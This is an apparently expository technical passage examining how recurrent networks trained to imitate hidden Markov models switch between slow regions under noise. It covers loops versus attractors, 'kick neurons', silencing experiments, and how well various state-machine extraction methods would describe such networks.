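When Torre and colleagues set the input to zero, each network's trajectories all converged to a single fixed point, whichever model it had learned to imitate. With noise as input, the hidden vector moved around a loop in one direction. It moved slowly through some regions, each with a different most likely output, and quickly between them. The network trained on the two-state model had one loop with two slow regions, and the one trained on the fully connected model had three loops, each joining a pair of slow regions.

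The loops appeared suddenly during training. The networks first settled on a fixed point, then briefly became unstable, and then began to circulate. The loss fell for a second time at this transition, which suggests that the loops allowed the networks to match their targets.

The networks may lack separate attractors without input because of their design rather than their training. The update above has no constant term, so a single unit of this kind has the update h′ = max(0, wh) when the input is zero. If its activity starts at a positive value, it shrinks to 0 when w is less than 1, grows without limit when w is greater than 1, and stays where it started when w is exactly 1, so no value of w gives a stable fixed point away from 0.

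The same is true for any number of units. Multiplying a hidden vector by a positive number multiplies the next hidden vector by the same number. If h is a fixed point other than zero, then 1.01h is one too. A network moved from h to 1.01h therefore stays there instead of returning to h, so h is not stable. If the equation is complete, no weights could have given these networks a separate stable fixed point for each state.

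The tanh unit that computes parity doesn't have this restriction, and neither do rectified linear units with a constant term, such as the pair that can store one bit. To show that training favours loops over attractors, a study would have to use networks that can form both.

One of Torre and colleagues' results suggests that the equation may be incomplete. If it were complete, doubling the noise would double every hidden vector, so the size of the loop would be proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. They report instead that the loop's size grows linearly with the variance. Either this relation is only approximate or the networks contain a term that the equation omits. If that term is a constant, the argument about their design no longer applies.

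### What disappears with the noise

Setting the input to zero also removes the noise's steady effect on the network. A rectified linear unit cuts off negative values, so its average activity is positive even when the noise has a mean of zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the unit receives nothing else, this average is about 0.4.

In *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) show that trained networks can come to depend on this effect. They trained networks to compute simple functions, with noise added before the activation function. If the training noise was strong enough, the networks were most accurate when tested with about the same amount of noise. Without noise, their outputs were systematically wrong because the points where the activity settled had shifted. Networks trained with noise added after the activation function were most accurate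 when tested without noise.

In Torre and colleagues' networks, the noise also enters before the activation function. The single fixed point therefore describes the networks under a condition that never occurred in training. A more suitable search could average the update over many noise draws and look for attractors of the averaged update.

### Three zones

Torre and colleagues described the activity under noise by measuring the residency time at many points of the hidden space. They started several short, noisy runs from each point and averaged the number of steps until the most likely output changed. They also counted how many times the trend in the most likely output's score reversed before the change, and how many directions the update stretched small displacements in.

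| Zone | Residency time | Reversals | Stretching directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 steps | 5 to 20 | Almost none |
| Kick zone | 2 to 8 steps | About 2 to 4 | A few |
| Transition | Less than 2 steps | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than in kick zones |

The clusters are the slow regions. A kick zone lies at the exit of each cluster, and a transition leads from there to the next cluster.

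Torre and colleagues then tested where noise affects the network's trajectory. They started 30 trajectories from the same point and gave each one different noise. When that point was in a cluster, the trajectories spread out, and some left through the kick zone while others turned back. When it was in a transition, they stayed close together until the next cluster. Noise therefore influences when the network leaves a cluster but has little effect on the transition that follows.

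The limits of 2 and 8 steps are the researchers' choice, so the exact borders of the zones depend on them.

### Why longer chains add no slow regions

The networks trained on chains of three, four and five states still had only two slow regions. Torre and colleagues found that the read-out changes instead. As the chain gets longer, the three directions in hidden space that determine the output probabilities lie less in the plane of the loop. Movement around the loop therefore changes the probabilities less, which produces the more even mixtures that the middle states require.

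The definition of the chains helps to explain why this is enough. Each additional state is a mixture of the two ends. In the three-state chain, for example, the middle state gives outputs 1 and 3 with a probability of 0.495 each. Longer chains also move faster, because Torre and colleagues fixed the probability of crossing the whole chain in the fewest possible steps at 0.05:

| States in the chain | Chance of moving to a given neighbour | Average stay at an end | Average stay in a middle state |
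|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 20 steps | – |
| 3 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps | 2.2 steps |
| 4 | 0.37 | 2.7 steps | 1.4 steps |
| 5 | 0.47 | 2.1 steps | 1.1 steps |

In the five-state chain, the model leaves a middle state after little more than one step on average, so a region where the network lingered for more than eight steps would imitate such a state poorly. But starting from one end, the chain takes about 13 steps on average to reach a state where the opposite output is more likely. Each slow region therefore plausibly represents a group of neighbouring states.

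An extraction from this network could therefore return two states for a five-state model and still describe the network's activity well. Similarly, the cyclic model has four pairs of neighbouring states, but Torre and colleagues' analysis found only two loops.

### Kick neurons

Torre and colleagues examined the weights of the network trained on the two-state model to find what causes the switches. Six of its 150 units stood out, which they call kick neurons. These form two groups of three, one for each direction of switching. The neurons in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group.

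Two larger populations, comprising about 70 neurons, drive the kick neurons. Each population excites itself, inhibits the other population, excites one group of kick neurons and inhibits the other group. Self-excitation allows a population to accumulate noise over many steps. A switch from cluster A to cluster B then happens as follows:

1. While the network is in A, the total input to the group that triggers this switch is far below zero, so these three neurons are silent.
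2. Noise builds up in the population that excites them, and their input rises towards zero. The hidden vector is now in the kick zone.
3. A small fluctuation lifts their input above zero, and they become active.
4. They excite one another and inhibit the opposing group, and the hidden vector moves quickly to B.
5. The other population and the other three neurons later bring the network back in the same way.

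Each group of kick neurons is silent in only one of the two clusters, although the name suggests a brief burst. The group that starts the switch to B still receives positive input after the network arrives there, so it may also help keep the network in B.

The networks trained on longer chains contained the same kind of circuit. The network trained on the fully connected model had three groups of kick neurons, and each group excited itself and inhibited the others.

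### Silencing and doubling the kick neurons

A pattern in the weights suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, so Torre and colleagues intervened on the network. They started it from a point in each cluster and ran it for 60 steps, once normally and once with some of its neurons changed. Both runs received exactly the same noise, so any difference between them came from the change.

| Change | Result |
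|---|---|
| Silence the kick neurons | The network stays in its cluster |
| Remove the noise they receive from their population | The network stays in its cluster |
| Double the activity of the kick neurons | The network switches but overshoots the other cluster |
| Double the noise they receive from their population | The network switches but overshoots the other cluster |
| Make similar changes to neurons outside the populations | The network switches as before |

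The silencing results are strong evidence that the network needs these neurons, and the noise that reaches them, to switch. The control experiments make it less likely that the switching stopped merely because the network was disturbed, but how strongly they support this depends on whether they changed as much activity as the main experiments did.

The intervention doesn't distinguish between starting a switch and completing it. Since the kick neurons for the switch to B are also active in B, silencing them might prevent the network from staying in B even if something else had started the switch. A more precise test would silence them only in the kick zone or only after the network had reached B.

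The experiment also doesn't distinguish a loop from a landscape with two wells. If B were a well that depended on certain neurons, silencing them would also trap the network in A. The experiment shows which neurons the switches require, but the evidence for the loop comes from the trajectories.

A two-state description cannot represent overshooting, because it has no state beyond B. If doubling the activity of the kick neurons only strengthened the transition from A to B, switches would become more frequent. A description must include the position of the hidden vector to predict an overshoot.

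### How regular are the switches?

Torre and colleagues compare the circuit with self-induced stochastic resonance, an effect in which noise causes surprisingly regular switching. *Stochastic periodic orbits in fast-slow systems with self-induced stochastic resonance* (Zhu and Nakao, 2021) analyses this effect in a simplified model of a neuron with a fast variable x and a slow variable y. For each value of y in a certain range, x has two stable values separated by a barrier. As y drifts, the barrier that keeps x at its current value shrinks, and noise eventually pushes x across.

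The switches are regular because the chance of crossing rises steeply as the slow variable y drifts. According to the formula that Zhu and Nakao use, with a noise strength of 0.1, the average wait for a crossing from one side is about 145,000 time units if y is held at −3, but only 18 if it is held at −4. The drift between these values takes about 100 units, so almost every crossing happens within a narrow range of y, and the period is nearly constant.

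Zhu and Nakao's model is only loosely comparable to Torre and colleagues' trained network. In the model, the noise acts on the fast variable and stronger noise makes the orbit smaller, whereas in the network, the slow populations accumulate the noise and stronger noise makes the loop larger.

Regular switching would also be a poor imitation of a hidden Markov model, whose stays vary widely in length. The following table compares the two-state model with two alternatives that have the same average stay:

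| Cause of a switch | Average stay | Stays of five steps or fewer | Stays of more than 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chance of 0.05 at every step | 20 steps | 23% | 13% |
| Four random events, each with a chance of 0.2 per step | 20 steps | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| A clock | 20 steps | 0% | 0% |

In a long recording, all three would produce each output equally often and change outputs at the same rate. They would also agree on how often each output directly follows each of the others. Torre and colleagues used these three measures and a fourth to compare the networks with their targets, so the clock could not be identified from any of these three measures.

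The other measure compares whole sequences, as the training loss does, and can in principle detect the difference. The distance between the selected networks' sequences and those of the hidden Markov model was close to the distance between two sets of sequences from the model. Torre and colleagues nevertheless describe the switching as quasi-periodic, and they don't report how the lengths of the stays are distributed. If the lengths are too regular, a hidden semi-Markov model, in which the chance of a switch depends on how long the current state has lasted, would describe the networks better.

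### What other extraction methods would return

Torre and colleagues didn't apply the extraction algorithms from the earlier sections to their networks, but we can make some predictions from their results. The table covers the network trained on the two-state model. Its last column refers to the four claims about an extracted machine: that it matches the recorded outputs, that it predicts new ones, that its states correspond to real divisions of the hidden space, and that its transitions cause the behaviour.

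| Method | Probable result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Search for attractors with zero input, as in the attractor-graph algorithm | One node and no edges | None of the four claims, because it describes only the autonomous dynamics |
| Group hidden vectors by their most likely output | Two states with random transitions | A match with the recorded outputs, and predictions if tests on new sequences succeed |
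| K-means on activity recorded under noise | Two or more states, depending on the number of clusters chosen | Real divisions of the hidden space, if the groups also differ in what happens next |
| Residency times | Two slow regions with kick zones and transitions between them | Real divisions of the hidden space |

The one-node graph and the two-state machine can both be correct because they describe the same network under different conditions. But a researcher who saw only the two-state machine might wrongly assume the network has two attractors.

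Extraction with queries isn't possible without changes, because L\* needs a finite list of input symbols and this network receives 100 random numbers at every step. Jacobsson's CrySSMEx wouldn't reach its normal stopping point if it ignored these random numbers, because vectors in the same region would still lead to different next states.

We also have to define fidelity differently, by comparing the probabilities that the machine and the network give to outputs, including long sequences of outputs. Two independent copies of the two-state hidden Markov model produce the same output on only 49% of steps, so even a perfect machine would score 0.49 if we compared its outputs with the network's one by one.

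Even perfect agreement on all these probabilities wouldn't determine the mechanism. Suppose we split state A into A1 and A2, both with the same output probabilities as A. Each moves to B with probability 0.05 and otherwise to A1 or A2 at random. The three-state model produces every sequence with the same probability as the two-state one, so we can't distinguish them from their outputs, however much data we collect. In the same way, a loop and a pair of wells could produce identical outputs.

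Networks trained on the same hidden Markov model can learn different kinds of hidden vectors for different tasks. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* studies networks that predict a model's next output instead of generating sequences. The hidden vectors of its trained linear networks represent the probability of each state. With the two-state model, an output of 1 shows that the model was in A, so the probability of A at the next step is 0.95. If the next output is 2, which is equally likely in both states, the probability falls to 0.905 for the step after that. A network has to represent such intermediate values to predict outputs, but it can generate sequences by representing one state at a time.

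Intervening on the hidden vector could test the two-state description of Torre and colleagues' network more directly. Under that description, moving the vector from one cluster to the other should change the outputs from mostly 1s to mostly 3s, and the next switch should come after 20 steps on average. Moving the vector from the middle of a cluster to its kick zone should not affect when the next switch comes, because a hidden Markov model has the same chance of switching at every step. The residency times suggest that it would, since the network leaves a kick zone within eight steps on average. Two states may therefore be enough to describe the outputs, but they omit the part of the hidden vector that determines when the network switches next.
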